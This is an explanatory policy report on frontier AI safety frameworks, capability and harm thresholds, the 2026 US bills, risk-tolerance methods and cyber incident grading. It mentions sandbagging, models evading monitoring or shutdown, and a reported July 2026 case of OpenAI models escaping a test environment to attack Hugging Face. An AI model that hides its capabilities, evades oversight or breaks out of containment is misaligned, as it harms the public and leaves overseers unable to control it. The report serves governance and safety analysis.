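Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself).

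OpenAI dropped political persuasion in 2025 because its risks didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories" because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which prevents the company from fully studying what a model would add to it. The same list includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself without permission, undermine its own safeguards, and deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging).

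The measurability criterion can exclude a serious danger because the tests for it are immature, although a threshold that nobody can test for is of little use. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is the hardest case because a model that was good at it could make the results for every other category unreliable. OpenAI plans to respond by finding tests that overcome the deception or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

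Legislation has already led OpenAI to address risks beyond its own list. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI addresses both in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels for that risk. It has drafted three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring its actions and reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is evading their control.

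### High and Critical

Each tracked category has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases a danger that already exists, while a model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat by itself when connected to equipment |
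| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new attack strategies when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months |

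At the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls against theft in every category. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before an external release. For cybersecurity, wide use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. A model skilled at breaking into systems might get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

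OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI treats this threshold mainly as an early milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the larger safety investments that the Critical threshold would require.

In all three categories, the main rule at Critical is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one. However, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* still used the 2025 wording in August 2026. Less than a month later, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity.

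OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has an early indicator and a late one. The early indicator is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI does not quantify. The late indicator is that a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this speed is sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three generations of models before it could confirm that it should have stopped.

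### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026, and three smaller revisions followed by the end of May. The last, version 3.3, changed the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons.

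Since the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included capability thresholds in its recommendations for the whole industry, as part of what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. OpenAI's thresholds mainly determine what OpenAI itself must do. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it to, which is useful but much weaker than an obligation to pause.

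Anthropic has also added regular reports that quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models. These reports partly make up for the weaker link between thresholds and duties, because they can cover dangers that no single model's test results would reveal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the reports.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate fit into one. After readers of version 3.0 asked what would have to double, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference matters because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration, so a company could pass Anthropic's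 threshold well before OpenAI's. However, the two figures use different baselines, and OpenAI's High level is meant to give an earlier warning.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower alert thresholds for its tests so that it has time to respond before a model reaches a critical level.

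### The cyber thresholds compared

Anthropic has no formal cybersecurity threshold, and the revisions it listed up to May 2026 do not include one. The table compares the other two developers' thresholds, with the words that require judgment in bold. Its last column gives the closest match among the factors lawyers use to decide whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force.

| Element | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind | Nearest legal factor |
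|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the targets | **Reasonably hardened** | **Hardened** | Not stated | Invasiveness |
| Breadth of the attacks | Enough to **scale** operations | **Many** critical systems | **High-impact** attacks | Severity |
| Human involvement | Automated **end to end**, or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | **Without human intervention**, or given only a **high-level** goal | **Sufficient** help to an attacker | Directness |
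| Amount of harm | Not stated | Not stated | **Severe** scale | Severity |
| Speed of harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Immediacy |

The word "many" could mean five systems or five hundred. Counting the systems would still not be enough, because a flaw in one program that runs on most of the world's servers can matter more than flaws in a dozen obscure programs.

A "hardened" target is one that its owner has made difficult to attack, but OpenAI doesn't specify a standard for it. The term also makes OpenAI's cyber threshold depend on the general state of defences as well as on the model's abilities. If defenders use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, systems that counted as hardened in 2025 may seem poorly protected two years later. A model that once met the threshold could then fall below it without any change in its abilities. That may be the right result, since the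 model would be less dangerous.

Even "without human intervention", which looks like the clearest phrase, leaves open whether restarting a stalled program or choosing between two targets counts as intervention. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains the threshold in plainer language as working "without a person guiding each step". A long attack in which a person intervened twice would not meet the original threshold but would meet this one. The explanation is only a summary for general readers, and OpenAI may not have intended any change, but it shows that two reasonable phrasings of the same threshold can classify the same attack differently.

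Applying OpenAI's biology threshold depends mostly on judging whether a model's help is "meaningful", and OpenAI gives no figure for this. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, it would have doubled that chance, but most people would still hesitate to call the help meaningful. They might feel differently if a million novices were trying.

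Government lawyers weigh severity, directness and immediacy together when they assess a single operation that has already happened. OpenAI considers severity and immediacy earlier, when it chooses which categories to track (the third and fifth criteria), and then leaves them out of the cyber threshold. Its testers therefore don't have to estimate how many people an attack would kill, but the threshold depends on an assumed link between capability and severe harm that nobody re-examines for each model.

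Developers also use directness in their thresholds, but they measure a different part of the causal chain. Lawyers count the steps between an operation and the harm it causes, while OpenAI looks at how much of the work of an attack humans must still do. OpenAI would therefore count a fully automated attack as direct even if it caused harm only slowly and through many people's reactions, for example by undermining confidence in the banks.

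These thresholds have no equivalent of presumptive legitimacy, the legal factor that makes acts resembling espionage or economic pressure less likely to count as force. Searching software for flaws is legal and valuable when the owner has agreed to it, and a model needs much the same skill for defence as for attack. OpenAI addresses legitimacy later, when it decides who may use the model and for what.

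### Why capability stands in for risk

A developer can measure a model's capability in-house before release, but it can't count would-be terrorists or inspect every electricity company's defences.

Those unknowns can outweigh differences in capability. Suppose one model raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and 10,000 people use it to attempt an attack. It adds about 200 successful attacks. A second model raises the chance from 1% to 50%, but its developer admits only carefully vetted customers, and just 20 people use it to attempt an attack. It adds about ten. A capability threshold set to catch the second model could easily miss the first, which in this example adds twenty times as many successful attacks.

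The example leaves out defences, which can also change the result. Two equally capable models pose different risks if software companies fixed most of the relevant flaws before one was released but not before the other. OpenAI argues that defenders should benefit from such models before attackers do.

OpenAI returns to some of these considerations when it assesses safeguards. For a model that has crossed a threshold, its staff list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, match each one to safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. They can take into account who will have access. This two-stage process is sensible because a false alarm at the threshold stage leads only to a closer look at the safeguards. But a model below every threshold doesn't have to go through the safeguards assessment, no matter how many people will use it.

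The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research programme at Oxford University, recommends building these factors into the risk tiers, so that evaluations account for users' abilities and the environment in which they use the model. This would catch the first model in the example, but it would require the information that developers lack, which is why Koessler and colleagues recommended relying mainly on capability. A modest compromise would be to lower the capability threshold for models that a company plans to offer to very large numbers of people.

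A capability threshold is also a poor measure of what a model is inclined to do, and the safeguards required at the High threshold mostly apply to release. Both limits became more serious in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after early signs of Astra's abilities and an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. The company announced an approach that would go beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

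In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally through a safety case. This is a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would need evidence of safety to continue, whereas a capability threshold requires extra safeguards when there is evidence that a model may be dangerous. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

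### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

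The most common omissions included numerical limits on acceptable risk and capability thresholds for pausing development. The lack of pause thresholds seems to conflict with a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development plans in eight companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both findings can be right, because a company that promises to stop if it can't make a model safe has stated a condition for halting without saying which capability would oblige it to stop. OpenAI's Critical levels are more specific than such a promise.

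The low scores are good evidence that the frameworks fall short of practice in older industries. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a company could raise its score just by writing a better document. Aviation's methods also rest on decades of accident data, so the frameworks lost some marks for omitting things that nobody yet knows how to do for AI. But most developers had also not named the capability at which they would pause, which doesn't require accident data.

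### A hazard scale set by government

A more basic complaint is that the companies write their own rules, which better wording would not change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have expertise the government needs, but objects to letting those who might gain from weak oversight set the standards. It also alleges that developers have retreated from commitments and reinterpreted their own requirements. In September 2026, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the US Senate to give the government the power to set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

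*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper without a named author, proposes federal hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly draw up the scale, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, to check that the safeguards match the hazard.

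The paper's approach is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Under the biosafety levels, laboratories need stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes, and they don't decide for themselves how dangerous a microbe such as Ebola is.

A common scale would let outsiders compare models from different developers. They can't easily compare a model that OpenAI rates High with one from Anthropic now, because Anthropic uses different thresholds and has none for cybersecurity. According to the paper, a common scale would also reduce uncertainty for courts deciding who is liable for harm. Government agencies could also work on nuclear risks, which OpenAI can't fully study because the information is classified.

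The main difficulty is that the agencies would face the same measurement problems as the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, analyzed a legislative blueprint from OpenAI and concluded that most of what such a regime would need did not exist yet, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. Six months is very little time to build them. The agencies could meet the deadline by borrowing the companies' wording, but the government's thresholds would then rely on the same vague terms, such as "many" and "hardened".

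The analogies are also imperfect. An inspector can weigh nuclear material, and a microbe has much the same properties in every laboratory, but a model's abilities depend on the tools people connect to it and the methods they discover after its release. Its hazard level could therefore be out of date within months. The paper also doesn't specify whether a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity but harmless in biology would receive one overall level or a separate level for each risk. Separate levels would be more sensible, since a single level would either impose biological safeguards on models that don't need them or hide the differences between risks.

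In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes a less centralised arrangement, in which each developer keeps its own published framework but the federal government sets minimum standards for it. This would be quicker to introduce and would leave companies room to improve their methods, but it would do less to make their thresholds comparable. The government would also still have to decide what counts as an adequate threshold.

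Moving the decision to the government would not necessarily make the thresholds clearer. According to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models by August 2026, using unspecified criteria. A developer in that position knows that a threshold exists but can't test its model against it. A published hazard scale would at least improve on that.

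## How much harm, and how much risk of it, is too much

Every capability threshold depends on a decision about which outcomes are bad enough to prevent. That decision has two parts. A harm threshold sets how much damage makes an outcome catastrophic, for example 50 deaths. A risk threshold sets how likely such an outcome may become before someone has to act, for example one chance in a thousand per year. A law with only a harm threshold doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths should stop a company from releasing a model.

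American legislators have so far put numbers on the harm and used adjectives for the probability.

### The figures

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the definition as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

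In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same two figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from July, has much lower thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

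| Text | People | Money | What the definition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Choosing which capabilities to track |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Publishing frameworks, reporting incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding share values | Publishing frameworks, reporting incidents |
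| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damages | Blocking a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 dead | At least $100 million in damage | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times California's in people harmed and 200 times in dollars. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property would far exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. But it can't rely on its own definition to comply with California law.

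Even the lower figures are well above the harm in some cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025, demanding up to $500,000 from each. If every victim had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a tenth of the House bill's figure and less than a hundredth of California's.

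### Where the numbers came from

The three texts agree on 50 people and $1 billion mostly because the later ones copied SB 53, so their agreement adds little evidence that the threshold is right. An earlier version of SB 53, described in another California State Assembly analysis, set the line at more than 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that New York's original act also used 100 until legislators brought it into line with California's. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework recommending a definition in line with SB 53, and its draft bill followed.

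The history also suggests that nobody derived the figures from a common measure of loss. When California's legislators halved the casualty threshold, they kept the damage threshold at $1 billion. Dividing the damage threshold by the casualty threshold gives $10 million per casualty before the change and $20 million after it. The same division gives $10 million per death in the House bill and roughly $100 million per casualty in OpenAI's definition. Probably nobody meant to endorse these rates. The two thresholds also apply separately, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

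Rough numbers are tolerable in a disclosure law. If California's threshold is too low, some companies write about risks unnecessarily, which is a minor burden. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures to help decide whether the government may keep a model off the market. A false alarm is then much more serious, so there is a case for requiring either greater harm or stronger evidence. The draft keeps the harm figures and adds the word "imminent".

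None of the definitions has a tier above "catastrophic". An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills five million are therefore classified the same way, although a sensible government would accept only a much smaller chance of the second.

States have never set a numerical threshold for an armed attack, and even France relies on words such as "substantial" and "significant". A government can consider the whole context of an operation that has already happened, whereas a developer needs a definition it can plan tests around. Most states would probably see an armed attack in a cyber operation that killed far fewer than 50 people, so the AI definitions set a higher threshold for deaths. Their threshold for economic damage is lower. Most estimates put the cost of NotPetya well above $1 billion, and no victim called it a use of force.

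### Which harms count

A large number of deaths is not enough to make an incident catastrophic under New York's act. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
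- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under the act, harm from a weapon counts if the model merely helped, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted largely alone. If criminals directed a model through each stage of an attack that did $5 billion of damage, the attack might fall outside the definition. It is getting harder to tell which attacks qualify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group had left 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign to AI. Someone would have to decide whether the remaining 10–20% amounted to "meaningful" oversight, a word the act doesn't define.

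New York also excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, in public sources other than AI models. OpenAI's "counterfactual" test is similar, but it compares a model with the tools of 2021, while New York's baseline changes as scientists publish more. A model could therefore fall outside New York's definition after a journal publishes the same information the model provides.

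The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a stock exchange crash could count as an armed attack. On the equivalent question for AI, New York's legislators decided that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as damage to property, so an AI system that caused a $500 billion fall in the stock market would not reach the threshold on that ground alone. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" seems to include such a loss.

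### Emergency powers in the 2026 bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The secretary would decide when an emergency justified an order, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* lists the triggers, which include deaths and damage, a model's attempts to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, and other losses of control. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work out which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

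Low thresholds make sense for the power to order a shutdown. Once ten people have died, the government no longer has to estimate whether the model can kill, and it can lift the order if the order turns out to be mistaken. The triggers based on behaviour would let the government act before anyone died, but only if somebody noticed the behaviour, so a model that hid its capabilities well would not set them off.

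The bills would have applied differently to the incident that prompted much of this activity. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. There is no sign that this caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but the government could probably still have acted under the Kill Switch Act, because losing control of a model is a trigger in itself. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls, and the government would also have had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damages.

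Critics of the draft have good reason to focus on imminence. If a model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen and the laboratory work takes a year, the risk is serious on the day of release, but most people wouldn't call the attack imminent. By the time the attack was imminent, blocking the model would achieve little. A court might read the word more broadly and find that the danger begins with the release. Anthropic's own June framework was less demanding. One of its options would let an agency act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. Imminence mattered there only for measures that had to take effect before a court ruled.

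Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on overriding state laws.

Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care instead. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that a draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether a step is reasonable normally depends on how likely and how large the harm is and how much it would cost to prevent. A duty of care therefore takes probability into account again, but a developer may not learn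 how much risk was too much until a regulator or a court disagrees with its judgment.

The government has already intervened without any of these laws, and no statutory harm figure limited its decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

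### From a tolerance to a capability threshold

The advice from Koessler and colleagues, to set capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds, connects the harm people fear with the capabilities that developers test. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company that trains or releases a frontier model always accepts some risk. It might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.
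2. Society cares about harm and its likelihood, so a limit on those is more principled than a limit on capabilities. It could take the form "the likelihood of X dollars of damage by cybercriminals must not rise by more than Y percentage points".
3. Analysts can map the paths from a model to the harm. They can then work backwards from the limit to the capability at which risk would exceed it, and to the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.
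4. Developers can currently test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks, so they should decide mainly by the capability thresholds.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and other industries state such limits. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Using a risk threshold indirectly, as the third step requires, is less common, but American nuclear regulators do it to decide which safety measures are adequate.

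In conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular risk (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI companies mostly started with capabilities instead. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the resulting thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. Few of the thresholds include quantities that would help anyone find out. One exception is from Magic, an AI developer that counts a model as critical if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold.

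The third and fourth steps are in tension. If risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, they are also an unreliable basis for setting the capability threshold used instead. An error in the estimate will produce a corresponding error in the threshold, which a precise capability test will hide.

Despite this objection, a weaker form of the proposal is still defensible. Analysts can make the estimate once, well before a launch, so that outsiders have time to criticise it. They can also err on the side of caution when they convert it into a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. But analysts have to redo the estimate when the number of attackers or the quality of the safeguards changes, or the capability threshold will gradually stop reflecting the risk.

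### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the derivation works. Suppose that people make 200 attempts a year at some catastrophic attack, and that a model raises each attempt's chance of success. Safeguards block some of the attempts from getting the model's help. Then:

Added annual risk = attempts × rise in success rate × share not blocked by safeguards

Suppose also that society will tolerate an added risk of 0.001 a year, or about one extra successful attack in a thousand years. Without safeguards, the success rate can rise by at most 0.001 ÷ 200, or five in a million. If safeguards block 90% of attempts, the limit is 50 in a million. The developer would set its capability threshold where it thinks a model would start to raise the success rate by that much.

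Nobody knows how many people try to carry out such attacks. The table shows the permitted rise if the guess of 200 is ten times too high or too low.

| Attempts per year | Permitted rise, no safeguards | Permitted rise, 90% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 in a million | 500 in a million |
| 200 | 5 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 2,000 | 0.5 in a million | 5 in a million |

A developer that planned for 200 attempts and faced 2,000 would impose ten times the tolerated risk while believing it had complied. If it planned for 2,000 as a precaution, the extra caution would cancel the benefit of its safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building margins of safety into thresholds for this kind of uncertainty. But a margin large enough to cover a tenfold error is burdensome, and companies will be tempted to argue for a smaller one.

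The permitted rises are also far smaller than anyone can measure. Testers would need about 600,000 attempts without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that a success rate is below five in a million. Developers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as written tests and small laboratory studies, and judge what the results imply about real attackers.

On these assumptions, even a small increase in a novice's chance of success, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, would be 200 times the limit without safeguards and 20 times the limit with them.

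The formula likely overstates how much safeguards reduce risk, because it assumes all attempts are equally likely to succeed. People who get around a model's safeguards are probably more skilled than those who give up, and so more likely to succeed. Blocking 90% of attempts could therefore remove much less than 90% of the risk.

The acceptable probability of an attack should also depend on how bad the attack would be. One chance in a thousand per year of an attack that kills 50 people means an average of 0.05 deaths a year. For an attack that kills a million, the same average would allow only one chance in 20 million per year. Many people would want an even lower limit, since a disaster on that scale could also do lasting damage to a society.

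### Estimating the probabilities

The main objection to this is that nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept that objection, so they give risk estimates only a supporting role.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. It proposes calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a method that other fields already use for risk management.

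A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors joined by arrows, each of which shows that one factor influences another. Every factor has a table of its probabilities for each combination of the factors that point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete scenario, and adding up the scenarios that end in harm gives the overall risk:

P(scenario) = product, over all factors, of P(factor | the factors that influence it)

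To build a network, researchers choose a threat and break it down into measurable factors. They take the probabilities from benchmarks, red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model do harm) and other evidence, including data about attackers and defences. They then calculate the risk and revise the estimate as new evidence comes in. The Berkeley paper applies this approach to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. It covers how realistic and personalised AI-written messages are, how far criminals can automate the rest of an attack, how many more attacks they launch, and how well AI-based defences work.

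A much smaller example with invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose a phishing campaign's success depends only on whether the model personalises messages well and whether the target's defences are up to date.

| | Defences up to date | Defences out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model personalises well | 10% | 30% |
| Model does not | 2% | 10% |

If testers think there is a 70% chance that the model personalises well, and 60% of targets have up-to-date defences, the campaign's overall chance of success is about 14%. If a new test then establishes that the model does personalise well, the chance rises to 18%. If the share of well-defended targets later grows to 90%, the chance falls to 12%, below the original 14%, even though the model is as capable as the testers had feared. A threshold based only on capability would not reflect that drop.

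The method makes assumptions visible. A critic who thinks 60% is too optimistic can change that number and see how much the result changes. This makes it harder for a company to understate the risk, provided it publishes its tables. The method also shows which unknown matters most, and so what to measure next.

A network doesn't supply the missing data, however. In the example with 200 attempts, it would show the tenfold uncertainty but not reduce it. Phishing is a favourable case because criminals do it constantly and companies can count the results. For a biological attack, most of the tables would contain expert guesses, and a chain of guesses can produce a precise-looking answer that deserves little trust. The method is therefore most convincing for frequent, moderate harms, whereas the statutes and safety frameworks mainly address rare, extreme ones.

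### Who should choose the tolerance

Deciding how much risk to accept requires value judgments that better estimates would not settle. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make these judgments, and note that American nuclear regulators consulted the public on theirs.

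Newman and colleagues argue that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", since the risks fall on everyone. They object that Google alone decided how to define its cyber threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety, and Newman and colleagues want academics and civil society to help set thresholds for AI.

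Companies know more about their models than anyone else, which is a reason for them to estimate the risk but gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The more serious obstacle to governments setting that limit is political. A government that announced a tolerance of one catastrophe per thousand years would be admitting that it accepts some chance of mass death, and its opponents would say so. It can avoid that embarrassment by leaving the number to companies or by using a word like "material" instead.

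Europe has mostly left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires measures against systemic risk to take account of its severity and probability, but sets no acceptable level. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice write their own criteria for accepting risk and have to justify them. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions in SB 53 need updating, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The state could use these reviews to revisit the figure of 50 people and to specify how likely a "material" risk has to be.

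China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, then matches countermeasures to the grade. These three dimensions correspond loosely to the quantities in the worked illustration. A more intelligent system can raise an attacker's chance of success further, a more widely used one reaches more potential attackers, and the scenario affects how much damage a failure can do. Scale is the most useful addition, because Western capability thresholds usually leave it out. The grades don't determine how much risk is acceptable, and the framework calls for research into consensus criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

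Whoever chooses the tolerance must also decide whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. If ten developers each add a risk of 0.001 a year, and their models help different attackers, the public faces an added risk of about 0.01 a year. If the models all help the same attackers, the total is lower, because someone who already has one capable model gains little from another. No developer can work out the total from its own tests. A regulator that saw all the assessments could set a limit for the industry and reduce each developer's share as more capable models appeared.

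## Grading incidents after they happen

A limit on acceptable risk applies before anything has gone wrong. After an incident, officials must decide within hours how serious it is, usually before they know who did it or how much damage there is. Their grade determines who takes charge and how urgently they respond. It doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, so officials can assign it without identifying the culprit.

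Governments have graded cyber incidents this way since the 2010s. Rules on AI incidents are newer, and they are cruder because most only specify which events a developer must report.

### National scales for cyber incidents

The American scale accompanied the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive usually called PPD-41. Level 0 is for an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event". Levels 1 to 4 depend on an incident's likely effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. A level 1 incident is unlikely to affect these interests, a level 2 incident may affect them, a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant impact. A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure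 services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant" and trigger the directive's coordination arrangements, according to a description of the scale held by the National Security Archive. The FBI then leads the investigation, while the Department of Homeland Security leads efforts to help the victim.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives each incident a score from 0 to 100 to place it on this scale. It rates the incident in eight categories, such as disruption to services, information lost and ease of recovery. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, CISA then multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* don't require the affected agency to describe the attacker, the effects on other sectors or the potential impact. CISA's analysts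 assess these because a victim rarely knows enough to do so.

A weighted average can hide one alarming score. If all eight categories had equal weight, an incident that scored 100 in one and 20 in each of the others would total only 30. CISA's actual weights differ, but any average has this effect to some extent.

Federal agencies must also report "major incidents" to Congress within seven days of identifying them. CISA suggests the label for any incident it grades at level 3, but the affected agency decides whether to use it.

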